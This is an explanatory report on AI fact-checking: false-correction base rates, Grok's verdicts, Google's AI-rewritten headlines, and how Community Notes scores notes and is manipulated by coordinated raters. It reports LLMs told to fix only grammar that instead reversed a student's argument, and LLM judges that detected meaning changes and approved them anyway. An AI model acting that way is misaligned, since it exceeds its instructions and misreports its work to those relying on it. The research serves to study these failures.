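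A slower system can still go wrong on facts that change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. If such answers were used as corrections, they could replace a resident's up-to-date figure or correct local rule with a wrong one.

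### One million claims

NPR's questions were all based on false stories, and Lin and Blachez tested only false claims. A chatbot that answered "false" to everything would have got the top score in both tests. On a platform, it would also put a correction on every true post.

The damage from false corrections depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims reaching a system that are false. For example, a system might check 1,000,000 claims, of which 50,000 (5%) are false. If it catches 90% of the false claims, it makes 45,000 right corrections. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950,000 true claims, it makes 47,500 false corrections, which is more than half of all its corrections.

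| Claims that are false | True claims wrongly flagged | Right corrections | Wrong corrections | Share of corrections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 5% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 50% | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of false claims that the system catches and *w* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

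share of corrections that are right = *cb* / (*cb* + *w*(1 − *b*))

When false claims are rare, *w* matters most, because the system applies it to nearly everything it reads.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the corrections are wrong. With 5% of claims false and 5% of true ones flagged, the system makes the right decision on 947,500 of the million claims, or 94.75%, which is slightly worse than the 95% it would get right by never correcting anything.

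Operators can make a system more cautious, so that it flags only the claims it rates most likely to be false. If it then caught only 60% of false claims but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of true ones, it would make 30,000 right corrections and 4,750 wrong ones, so 86% would be right. It would also miss 15,000 false claims that the less cautious system caught. Human review is another option, but it is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid professionals about $7.50 per claim to check claims from scratch. At that price, reviewing all 92,500 corrections in the first example would cost about $694,000.

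Nobody knows Grok's error rates on ordinary posts, but Wack and Warren's data allow a rough guess for posts that people question. They used Sonar, a search-based model from Perplexity, to check a sample of posts on which Grok had already given a verdict. Sonar's verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Sonar were always right, Grok would have wrongly flagged about one true post in five. At that rate, checking a million claims, 5% of them false, would produce about 190,000 wrong corrections and fewer than 45,000 right ones.

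The guess probably overstates Grok's errors on an ordinary feed. The calculation counts Sonar's mistakes as Grok's, and people ask Grok about doubtful posts, which are harder to judge than most. But the calculation misses any mistake on which Sonar and Grok agree.

### The true posts that people doubt

A system that checks posts only when users ask handles a different mix of claims from one that scans every post. Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the replies from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true, excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies. Grok rated 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those were rated true. It gave mixed verdicts on many others.

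These are Grok's verdicts, so the real share could be different, but the estimate held up under several checks. It was 50.2% with Sonar's judgments as the reference, and between 49% and 59% in every topic the researchers looked at. If about half of the doubted posts are false, Grok's corrections on request resemble the last row of the table, where 95% of corrections are right. The same system would do far worse if X had it check every post unprompted.

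The result also means that many people who ask are doubting an accurate claim and need it confirmed. Grok can do that, and its median reply time was 59 seconds, but only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link.

Community Notes contributors may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules deny such notes helpful status, so the public never sees them. Wack and Warren found this filter in the programme's published code. Contributors had written 2,981 of these confirming notes on the posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. Raters marked the confirming notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for the critical ones.

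X suspended statuses for confirming notes in March 2022 because raters often said the post didn't need a note. That objection is fair when nobody questions the post, but somebody had questioned every post in this sample. X later restored the statuses for these notes except "helpful", which it says it plans to allow.

Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations that Wack and Warren analysed, 8% were "true". One exception was Wisconsin Watch, a US news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, where 73.7% of verdicts were "true". The difference probably comes largely from who chooses the claims. A platform that tuned a system on fact-checkers' archives and then ran it on ordinary posts would be applying it to a very different mix of claims.

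Failing to confirm true claims can do serious harm. On the first day of the 2026 war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 160 children and five staff. Videos and photos from the school spread on X, and several posts claimed that they came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings to people who asked. X's rules allowed a Community Note under the posts that dismissed the footage, but not one under the footage itself to say that it was real.

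## What changes when a claim is reworded instead of annotated?

Google's AI-written headlines are one of the best-documented cases of AI replacing words that other people published. The headlines summarise news stories, and Google didn't intend them as corrections, so they are evidence of what replacement does to a claim but not of how well a system rewords claims it has judged false.

### Google's AI-written headlines

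In late 2025, Google began testing AI headlines of about four words in Discover, the news feed on many Android home screens, in place of the ones publishers had written. Hollister (2025) collected examples for The Verge, a technology news site, in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*. In one headline, Ars Technica compared the Steam Machine, a games computer from Valve, to a console but told readers "don't expect it to be priced like one". Google's AI replaced this with "Steam Machine price revealed", though Valve hadn't revealed a price. It gave the headline "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" to an article about a single German retailer that sold more AMD graphics cards than Nvidia ones in one week.

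Other replacements, such as "Origami model wins prize", were accurate but dull. Hollister was looking for bad headlines, and The Verge's owner is suing Google over advertising technology, so these examples don't show how often the headlines were wrong. Google hasn't published an error rate.

In January 2026, Google's AI gave a PCMag explainer on US restrictions on foreign drones the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", as Hollister (2026) reported in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. The government had not dropped its ban. The Commerce Department had abandoned a separate plan to restrict imports, which action by the Federal Communications Commission had made redundant. PCMag had published the explainer partly because misleading headlines elsewhere suggested that the ban was gone, so Google's headline repeated the false claim that the article was, in effect,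 fact-checking.

Discover carried a notice, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", but readers saw it only if they tapped "See more", and it didn't specify which words the AI had written. 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* points out that this made the headline look like the publisher's own. According to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026), cards with AI headlines also have subtler signs, including several outlets' icons, a label such as "Android Authority +11" and no Follow button. Tapping the label opens a list of the source articles with their original headlines, but this helps only readers who already suspect something.

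Google first described the headlines as "a small UI experiment". In January it told The Verge that they were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". It also argued that each headline covers a topic reported by several sites and is "not a rewrite of an individual article headline". Android Authority accepts that this is strictly true. But each card shows one outlet's picture, and tapping the picture opens that outlet's article, so most readers will take the headline to be that outlet's. The argument also doesn't excuse the PCMag headline, which was false about the topic as well as the article.

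By March 2026, staff at The Verge had found AI-written headlines in Google's search results too. "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" had become "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that an LLM had generated the new headline from text on the page (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* reports that the phrase appears nowhere in the article. These accounts can both be true, since an LLM can compose a new phrase from text it has read. Google has changed page titles in search results for years, and an analysis of more than 80,000 titles found that it had changed 61%. But the older system chose among wordings already on the page, whereas the LLM could add words that nobody at The Verge had written.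 The search results carried no notice of the change.

Google has since backed away from this in Search. It said any launch would not use a generative model, according to heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026), and it told CJR in April that it had no plans to roll the feature out, though similar experiments would continue. Google has gone further in Discover, where it has started replacing some publishers' links with AI-written posts that summarise several stories at once, according to Tobitt's *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (2026). By October, Google was advertising jobs on teams that generate AI content for Discover, according to Southern's *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (2026).

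The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to let publishers withhold their content from its AI search features without being penalised in ordinary results, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must also take reasonable steps to credit its sources clearly and accurately. According to the full decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA dropped a reference to measurements of factual accuracy after Google objected. It also declined to require a complaints process for misattributed content because Google might have to handle complaints from a sizeable fraction of several billion websites. A publisher whose article is falsely summarised can withdraw the article from the AI features, but the rules don't entitle it to a correction.

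### Do light edits change the meaning?

Google's AI had to compress a whole story into a few words, so some loss was inevitable. A correcting system would usually have more room, and its operator could tell it to change as little as possible. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs follow such an instruction.

The researchers used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay and the student had then revised it, which gave the researchers human revisions for comparison. They gave the original essays and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to fixing only its grammar.

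To measure the change, they used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *e*(*x*) is the embedding of text *x*, then

change = *e*(revised essay) − *e*(original essay)

An arrow represents each revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, because each student had changed different things. The LLMs' arrows were long and nearly parallel, and they ended in a region where no student's essay had been. All three LLMs showed this pattern, though less strongly when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

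Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so a long arrow doesn't prove that an essay's argument changed. The LLMs certainly changed the style, cutting pronouns by 31% to 56% and increasing adjectives by 40% to 87% under the minimal-edit instruction. The experts' comments also covered content, which may have led the LLMs to do more than fix grammar. But some edits plainly changed the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the reverse, and dropped "perhaps". It also added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap" the technology's advantages. Across the essays, the LLMs tended to move the argument toward support for self-driving cars.

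These were small, cheap models, and the strongest LLMs of late 2026 may follow such instructions better. However, a platform rewording millions of posts would have a financial reason to choose a small, cheap model.

An operator might add a second LLM to check that each rewrite preserves the original meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, audited such checkers by changing the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always", from "may" to "will", or from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four LLMs then judged whether each altered passage still meant the same as the original, so every approval was a mistake. In a second round, they judged versions in which one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything except the altered sentence. In a third, they judged the same reworded passages with a short checklist covering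 changes in certainty, frequency, scope and cause.

| Model acting as judge | Approved the altered claim alone | Approved it in a reworded passage | Approved it in a reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

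Rewording the surrounding text made every judge more lenient, by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points on the passages that had results in both rounds. The judges sometimes detected the change and still approved it. DeepSeek described a change from "often" to "always" as "minor" and approved the passage. The checklist removed most of these errors, which is encouraging because it requires almost no extra resources. But Kaliutau didn't include faithful rewrites of whole passages, so we can't tell from his test how many good rewrites the checklist would block.

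Kaliutau planted the altered claims himself, so the table shows how the checkers performed, not how often LLMs alter claims when they reword a text. However, he reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them, although Gemma had been told to keep every fact and qualification. His results also cast doubt on IBM's test, in which an LLM judged that the system had preserved the meaning of up to 87% of true claims. If that judge was as lenient as most of Kaliutau's were without a checklist, the real figure was lower.

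### What a rewrite can drop

Suppose a platform rewords posts and statements about Mill Road bridge. In these invented examples, the rewrite reads well and keeps every number:

| What is lost | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The bridge may stay shut until spring." | "The bridge will stay shut until spring." |
| Date | "Inspectors found 4 cracked beams in March." | "The bridge has 4 cracked beams." |
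| Attribution | "My neighbour says the inspectors never came." | "The inspectors never came." |
| Quotation | "The mayor called the bridge 'perfectly safe'." | "The mayor had no concerns about the bridge." |
| Irony | "Lovely work on the bridge, council. Only 11 cracks!" | "The council has done good work on the bridge, which has only 11 cracks." |
| Deliberate ambiguity | "We will reopen the bridge when it is safe." | "The council will reopen the bridge when its beams pass inspection." |

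Losing the attribution can turn a true statement into a false one. If the neighbour said that the inspectors never came but was wrong, the original is still an accurate report of what the neighbour said, while the rewrite is false. Losing the date makes a statement that was true in March look like a statement about today. Google's AI made this kind of mistake with the January 2026 headline "ASUS ROG Ally X arrives", about a games device that had been on sale since 2024. Rewording can also lose irony. The Verge's Copilot headline mocked Microsoft, but the rewrite was a vaguer joke about marketing teams.

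Removing ambiguity often improves a claim, but some words, such as "harmful" or "qualified", have several legitimate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when an LLM settles on one of those meanings and so bypasses the discussion through which people would normally work out, or argue over, what the word should mean. In one of the paper's examples, a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot playing Jay Gatsby was asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, which readers have interpreted in many ways. It replied that the light "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy", which a student could easily take as the correct answer.

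Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people settle the meanings of words all the time. They think LLMs differ because one model answers an enormous number of questions, people tend to treat its polished reply as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure to appeal to. If a court decides what "safe" means, the losing side can read its reasons and appeal. They also accept that an LLM often has to pick one meaning to be useful. Their paper classifies possible harms but doesn't measure how common those harms are.

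Correction systems have an extra reason to settle on one meaning of an ambiguous claim, because they can't check it otherwise. "The bridge isn't safe" might mean that it can't carry lorries, that cyclists get hit on it, or that it's too dark at night. If the system retrieves only the beam inspection, it can check only the first meaning, and a rewrite will tend to adopt it. The formal task of error correction rewards this because it requires the evidence to support the new sentence. A resident who was worried about cyclists would find their post discussing load limits. An annotation might make the same mistake, but readers could see that the note addressed a different question.

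### Whose words are they?

Replacing a post's wording can make people appear to say things they never said. Suppose the platform replaces the Mill Road post with its own sentence about 4 cracked beams and leaves the resident's name and photo above it. The sentence may be true, but the resident didn't write it. Neighbours will reasonably conclude that someone who had accused the council now accepts its account.

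Publishers have made the same complaint about Google's AI headlines, which appear next to the names of the outlets whose stories they link to. Heise online notes that readers usually blame the outlet when a headline is wrong. A writer at PC Gamer asked readers not to hold staff responsible for "BG3 players exploit children", Google's headline for a story about the video game *Baldur's Gate 3*. Jim Fisher, who wrote PCMag's drone story, told Hollister that the false headline made him "feel icky". A publisher can at least respond in an article, but most people whose posts a platform reworded would have no comparable audience and might not notice the change. Legal liability for the change is a separate question.

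Annotation keeps the platform's words separate from the author's. The note can still be wrong or unfair, but a reader can tell who wrote what.

Rewording a claim also removes the record of what someone said, which matters most when the correction is false. If a second inspection confirms 11 cracked beams, readers of the annotated post can see that the resident was right and the note was wrong. The rewritten post no longer includes the figure of 11, so readers can't see that the system made a mistake. Outsiders can't measure an operator's error rate if the operator replaces the claims it judged and doesn't publish the originals.

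Rewording a claim can cause harm even when the correction is true. If a minister gives a false figure and the platform quietly replaces it with the right one, voters never learn that the minister got it wrong. Journalists and opponents lose the statement they would have challenged, and the minister looks better informed.

People may also see different versions. When heise online searched from Germany on 22 March 2026, Google showed the original headlines of the two articles from The Verge that it had reworded for other people. Search Engine Journal found no tool that told publishers when Google had changed a headline, so publishers had to check by hand. The new summary posts in Discover go further by combining many articles into one post. Tobitt describes one that grouped articles from 14 publishers about Jennifer Lopez appearing at an Ariana Grande concert. Nicola Agius, who manages search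 and Discover at the publisher Reach, could open only the article from *People*, although the outlets had taken several angles.

### Would replacement correct more people?

The main argument for replacement is that readers often ignore annotations, whereas everyone who reads a reworded sentence sees the right figure. The original wording also isn't always worth protecting. Hollister found a headline from the entertainment site Screen Rant about a free download of a *Star Wars* game, but the offer was one code for one winner in the UK. An accurate replacement would have saved readers some trouble, though Google's AI did not change the headline.

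The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. A proper test would show some people a false claim with a note and others only the corrected wording, then ask both groups what they believed. Neither Abdulhai and colleagues nor Kaliutau measured readers' beliefs. Google says its headlines do well on user satisfaction, but heise online points out that it isn't clear whether or how Google measured this, and people can be satisfied with a false headline. The notice hidden under "See more" suggests that few readers see a badly placed disclosure, but it is little help in estimating how many would read a prominent note.

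Even if the argument is right, replacement spreads the system's errors as widely as its corrections. Take the system from the million-claim example, which made 45,000 right corrections and 47,500 wrong ones when 5% of claims were false. Suppose each post has 100 readers and 20 of them read notes:

| | Readers who see a right correction | Readers who see a wrong correction |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 900,000 | 950,000 |
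| Replacement | 4,500,000 | 4,750,000 |

Replacement reaches five times as many people as annotation in both columns, but the share of corrections that are right stays at 49%, so most of the extra readers would be worse off. If half of the claims were false, the same system would be right 95% of the time, and the extra reach would look much more attractive. The table also makes replacement look better than it is, because the 950,000 people who read a wrong note can still see the original claim and may side with its author, while the 4,750,000 who read a wrong replacement can't see the original.

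An operator could combine rewording with annotation by replacing the words, adding a notice and letting readers tap to see the original, as X does with its translations. But if readers skip a note correcting a figure, many of them will also skip a notice that the author wrote something else.

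## How does Community Notes decide which corrections people see?

Community Notes adds notes to posts without rewriting them. Its contributors write far more notes than the public sees, so X's method for choosing which ones to display matters a great deal.

Community Notes began as a US pilot called Birdwatch, where a note at first passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". This favoured whichever side sent more raters. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by Twitter employees, describes the replacement, a bridging algorithm that looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. This method is still the core of X's system.

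### How the algorithm scores a note

Each rating becomes a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm then predicts every rating as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

Here *μ* is a baseline for the whole programme, and *i*ᵤ is higher for raters who are generous to notes in general. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a viewpoint scale, *f*ᵤ, by the note's position on the same scale, *f*ₙ. The product raises the predicted rating when both positions are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's own term, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful people found the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoints would explain.

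The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, without being given data on who is on the left or the right. It searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, so two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up on opposite sides of the scale. Wojcik and colleagues also added a penalty for large values, which is five times higher for *μ*, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ than for the viewpoints. The algorithm therefore uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as it can, and a note gets a high *i*ₙ only if people with different viewpoints liked it.

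In 2022 a note became public if *i*ₙ was at least 0.40, was labelled "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below, and otherwise stayed at "needs more ratings". Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, report in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that the 0.40 threshold still applies. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists further conditions, including that *f*ₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean heavily to one side. Since late 2025 X has also run a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

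In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the single scale that Community Notes uses worldwide with the politics of X users in 13 countries, which they inferred from the members of parliament that people follow. The scale matched the main political divide in every country. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

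### Two notes on the bridge post

Suppose contributors write two notes on the Mill Road post. Note A gives the figure from the inspection report, 4 cracked beams out of 14, with a link. Note B says "Another smear from people who have always hated this council." A hundred people rate each note. Council supporters all have a viewpoint of +1, critics all have −1, nobody is unusually generous with ratings, and *μ* is 0.3.

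| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who found it helpful | 45 of 50 | 90 of 90 |
| Critics who found it helpful | 35 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 80% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Note's own term, *i*ₙ, before the penalty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note's own term after the penalty | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The old 84% rule would have published note B and rejected note A. The bridging algorithm does the reverse. For note A, the predictions have to match an average rating of 0.9 among supporters and 0.7 among critics:

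0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.9
0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.7

which gives *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0.1. For note B the two averages are 1 and 0, so *i*ₙ is only 0.2. Recruiting more supporters wouldn't rescue it. The baseline and the shared viewpoint already account for 0.8 of each supporter's rating of 1, and the 0.2 left over is well short of 0.40 however many supporters turn up.

The penalty also means that a good note needs a fair number of ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works as if every note began with about nine imaginary ratings that contribute nothing. If *k* is the number of real ratings,

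*i*ₙ after the penalty = (*i*ₙ before the penalty) × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

Note A scores 0.46 with 100 ratings, and X displays it. With 10 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.26 and stay hidden. It needs 36 ratings in those proportions for X to display it.

X reruns the calculation every hour. When a note passes, X holds it back briefly before showing it. A note can gain or lose helpful status during its first two weeks, after which its status is permanent.

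### Are the notes accurate?

Wojcik and colleagues mostly tested whether people found the notes helpful. In a survey of Twitter users, Republicans rated the bridging algorithm's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. But readers can be wrong about whether a note is helpful.

Better evidence on accuracy comes from medicine. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The experts who compared Community Notes with MUSE judged notes on a mix of subjects and were much more critical. A note on vaccines can draw on years of published trials, so the 98% figure probably overstates the accuracy of notes in general.

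A wrong note can also do damage without reaching helpful status. In October 2025 the news channel MSNBC posted video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, and an AI note writer proposed a note saying that the footage dated from 2017. The BBC and NewsGuard confirmed that it was from that month's protest. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

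The algorithm did what its designers wanted here by keeping a false correction off a true post. The draft leaked because contributors have to see unapproved notes to rate them, as Mohammadi et al. (2026) illustrate with examples. Anyone who saw only the screenshot could have mistaken the draft for a finished correction, and a supporter of the protests had no note to point to that said the video was real.

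### Why most notes never appear

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues found that 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% were rated not helpful and 88.1% needed more ratings. Some of the notes in that last group argue that a post needs no correction, and X doesn't display those. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti excluded these and notes with fewer than five ratings, and still found that only 11.97% reached helpful status.

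The label "Needs more ratings" is misleading because it covers two different problems. Some notes have plenty of ratings but are stuck because the camps disagree, while others haven't attracted enough raters. Laprevotte found that of 529,847 notes that met every condition except the 0.40 threshold, 33.7% would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Most of these were unlikely to get them, since 68.8% of those old enough to judge received no further ratings from qualified contributors after the third day.

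X could publish some of these notes without lowering its standards much. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule would have published 35,945 that X did not, and a broader sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. The rule would not have published about a quarter of the notes that X did.

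The notes that do pass often arrive late. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in early 2025, half of the successful notes gained helpful status within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being submitted, and half did so within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the original post. Much of the delay therefore probably came before anyone had written a note.

Faster rating would do little for the notes on which the camps disagree, and those are concentrated in politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all the notes from the same weeks:

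| Election | Election notes that X displayed | All notes that X displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation did far better, at 39%. Hardly anyone's politics give them a reason to defend a fake investment scheme.

These percentages don't show how many election falsehoods went uncorrected, because some of the rejected notes were surely bad. A campaign season produces plenty of notes like note B. NewsGuard instead started with posts it had already found to be false. In October 2026 it reported that 93.1% of the false claims it reviewed about the US midterms had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Thirteen posts had one, which implies a sample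 of roughly 190. One of the false posts said that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

NewsGuard chose the posts, and the figure counts every post without a displayed note, whether raters disagreed about a draft note or nobody wrote one. Even so, it strongly suggests poor coverage of the falsehoods that matter most in an election.

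### Agreement is a test of acceptability

The formula uses only ratings, so it measures whether people who usually disagree find a note acceptable, not whether the note is true. Acceptable notes are often accurate, because raters can open the links, and 96.2% of the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied had at least one link. But people who usually disagree can still accept an inaccurate note or fail to agree on an accurate one.

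Supporters and critics can make the same mistake. If a second inspection had found 11 cracked beams and neither side had heard about it, both might approve note A, and X would attach a false correction to a true post. Wojcik and colleagues recognised that raters might approve misleading notes that fit what they already believed. Bridging guards against this only when one camp holds the belief and the other doesn't.

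One of the Community Notes safeguards could make this problem worse. The 2022 version ignored ratings from contributors whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. This removes careless and malicious raters, but it would also count against an engineer who knew about the second inspection and contradicted the majority.

Judging by the election figures, the opposite failure is more common. Suppose the council denies having known about the cracks, and somebody finds emails proving it did. A note quoting the emails would be accurate, but if enough of the council's supporters rejected it, its score would stay below 0.40 and the denial would go uncorrected.

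Wojcik and colleagues chose to limit the number of bad notes shown, even if many good ones stayed hidden, because bad notes would harm the community and Twitter's reputation. That was a sensible choice for a system that anyone can write for, given how much damage false corrections do when most posts are true. But readers can't tell why a post has no note. The post may be accurate, nobody may have looked at it, or half the raters may have refused to admit that it was false.

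In return, no single camp can impose its version. If the council told all its staff to approve a note calling the bridge perfectly safe, the algorithm would attribute most of their support to a shared viewpoint. A governing party or a platform's owner would face the same obstacle. X also says that notes don't represent its viewpoint and that its teams can't edit them. Musk's own posts can receive notes too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 3% of his posts with proposed notes ended up with a displayed one.

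That restraint gives the notes a credibility that an official correction may lack. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the programme as a way to reach people who would dismiss corrections from officials. DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several campaigns, has supported the idea since 2022, but also writes that "consensus has its limits". X has earned trust from both camps partly by staying out of the arguments between them, and elections consist mostly of such arguments.

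### Manipulating the ratings

Anyone who wants to get a bad note shown on a post has to win over raters from both camps, or appear to. Keeping a good note off is easier, because it takes only enough disagreement to hold the note's score below 0.40. Most known manipulation attempts have tried to hide notes.

Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the UK's 2024 election on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets negatively and wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high proportion of the notes they opposed lost helpful status. Two of the accounts did almost nothing outside the election. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and says that some of their objections were fair. Five accounts are a small part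 of the audience for a prime minister's tweets, so some of the notes may have lost helpful status because of ratings from ordinary Conservative supporters alone.

In a much larger and open campaign in the United States, a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached helpful status about three hours after the post appeared, but about 24 hours after the appeal it was back at "needs more ratings", according to CJR. CJR's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

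Claims about the Harris campaign are harder to assess. The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, quoted a user of the campaign's Discord server as wanting volunteers to "block" notes they didn't like. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that fewer than 0.1% of the campaign's posts with proposed notes had a note displayed. That could reflect an organised effort, but it could also reflect millions of Democrats and Republicans disagreeing on their own in the last months of a presidential race.

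Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggest that coordinated raters can stop notes of one political leaning from appearing without affecting any others. Indicator reports that 5% to 20% of raters were enough. The simulations used artificial raters and the basic algorithm, without X's other defences.

X does have other defenses. Selvam and colleagues found that small coordinated groups could in principle also raise some weak notes above the threshold, and they report that X has since deployed countermeasures. Social Media Today explains that when X detects coordinated ratings, it treats them as if they came from one user. X itself says only that such ratings won't help a note achieve helpful status. That covers people who push a note up, but it is less clear how well X's defenses work against people who vote one down, as the Telegram subscribers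 did, especially if most of them are real users who agree with the channel.

### Meta's version

Meta adapted X's published algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta tells contributors that how they rate things is one clue to whether their views differ. The number of ratings a note needs depends on who has rated it and how often they usually disagree. According to Meta's account in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), every note must include one link, and private posts and Marketplace listings can't have notes.

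Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes about 6% of proposed notes, compared with 9% on X. Meta's notes appear on very few of the Instagram posts that AFP has debunked, and the company told Mantzarlis that its programme is newer than X's and needs time to establish itself. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that the programme will appear to correct falsehoods while the most polarising ones go without a note.

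The midterms were a first large test of Community Notes on Meta's platforms. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) counts 6,519 notes in the month before the vote, or a little over 200 a day across three of the largest social networks. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, which is a gain because Meta used to forbid its professional fact-checkers from flagging politicians' false posts. Many of the others added unnecessary context or gave an opinion, so a note can win agreement from both camps without correcting anything.

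Mantzarlis had to collect the notes from a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard, which displays about 40 helpful notes from the previous day. X publishes its code, along with every note and rating, and according to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), this openness has let outsiders find problems and help fix them. In March 2026 the Board said that Meta had promised data "on par" with X's. By November Meta still hadn't published the ratings, and it declined to discuss its plans. Outsiders therefore have no ratings to check for, say, five accounts voting down notes on a party's Facebook posts.

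## Does human rating keep AI-written notes in check?

X has let AI accounts propose Community Notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 they were writing more than half of the notes that readers saw. Human raters still have to approve every note before it appears. Because notes only annotate posts, even a bad one leaves the original readable, but X's protection against bad notes now depends on how well volunteers judge AI-written ones.

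The most detailed account of AI note writers comes from X itself. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) sets out the rules for them and describes how the largest, X's own Community Writer, works. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind X and Grok, and three of them helped write the 2022 paper that introduced the bridging algorithm. They know the system well but have an interest in making it look good.

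### How an AI account earns the right to write

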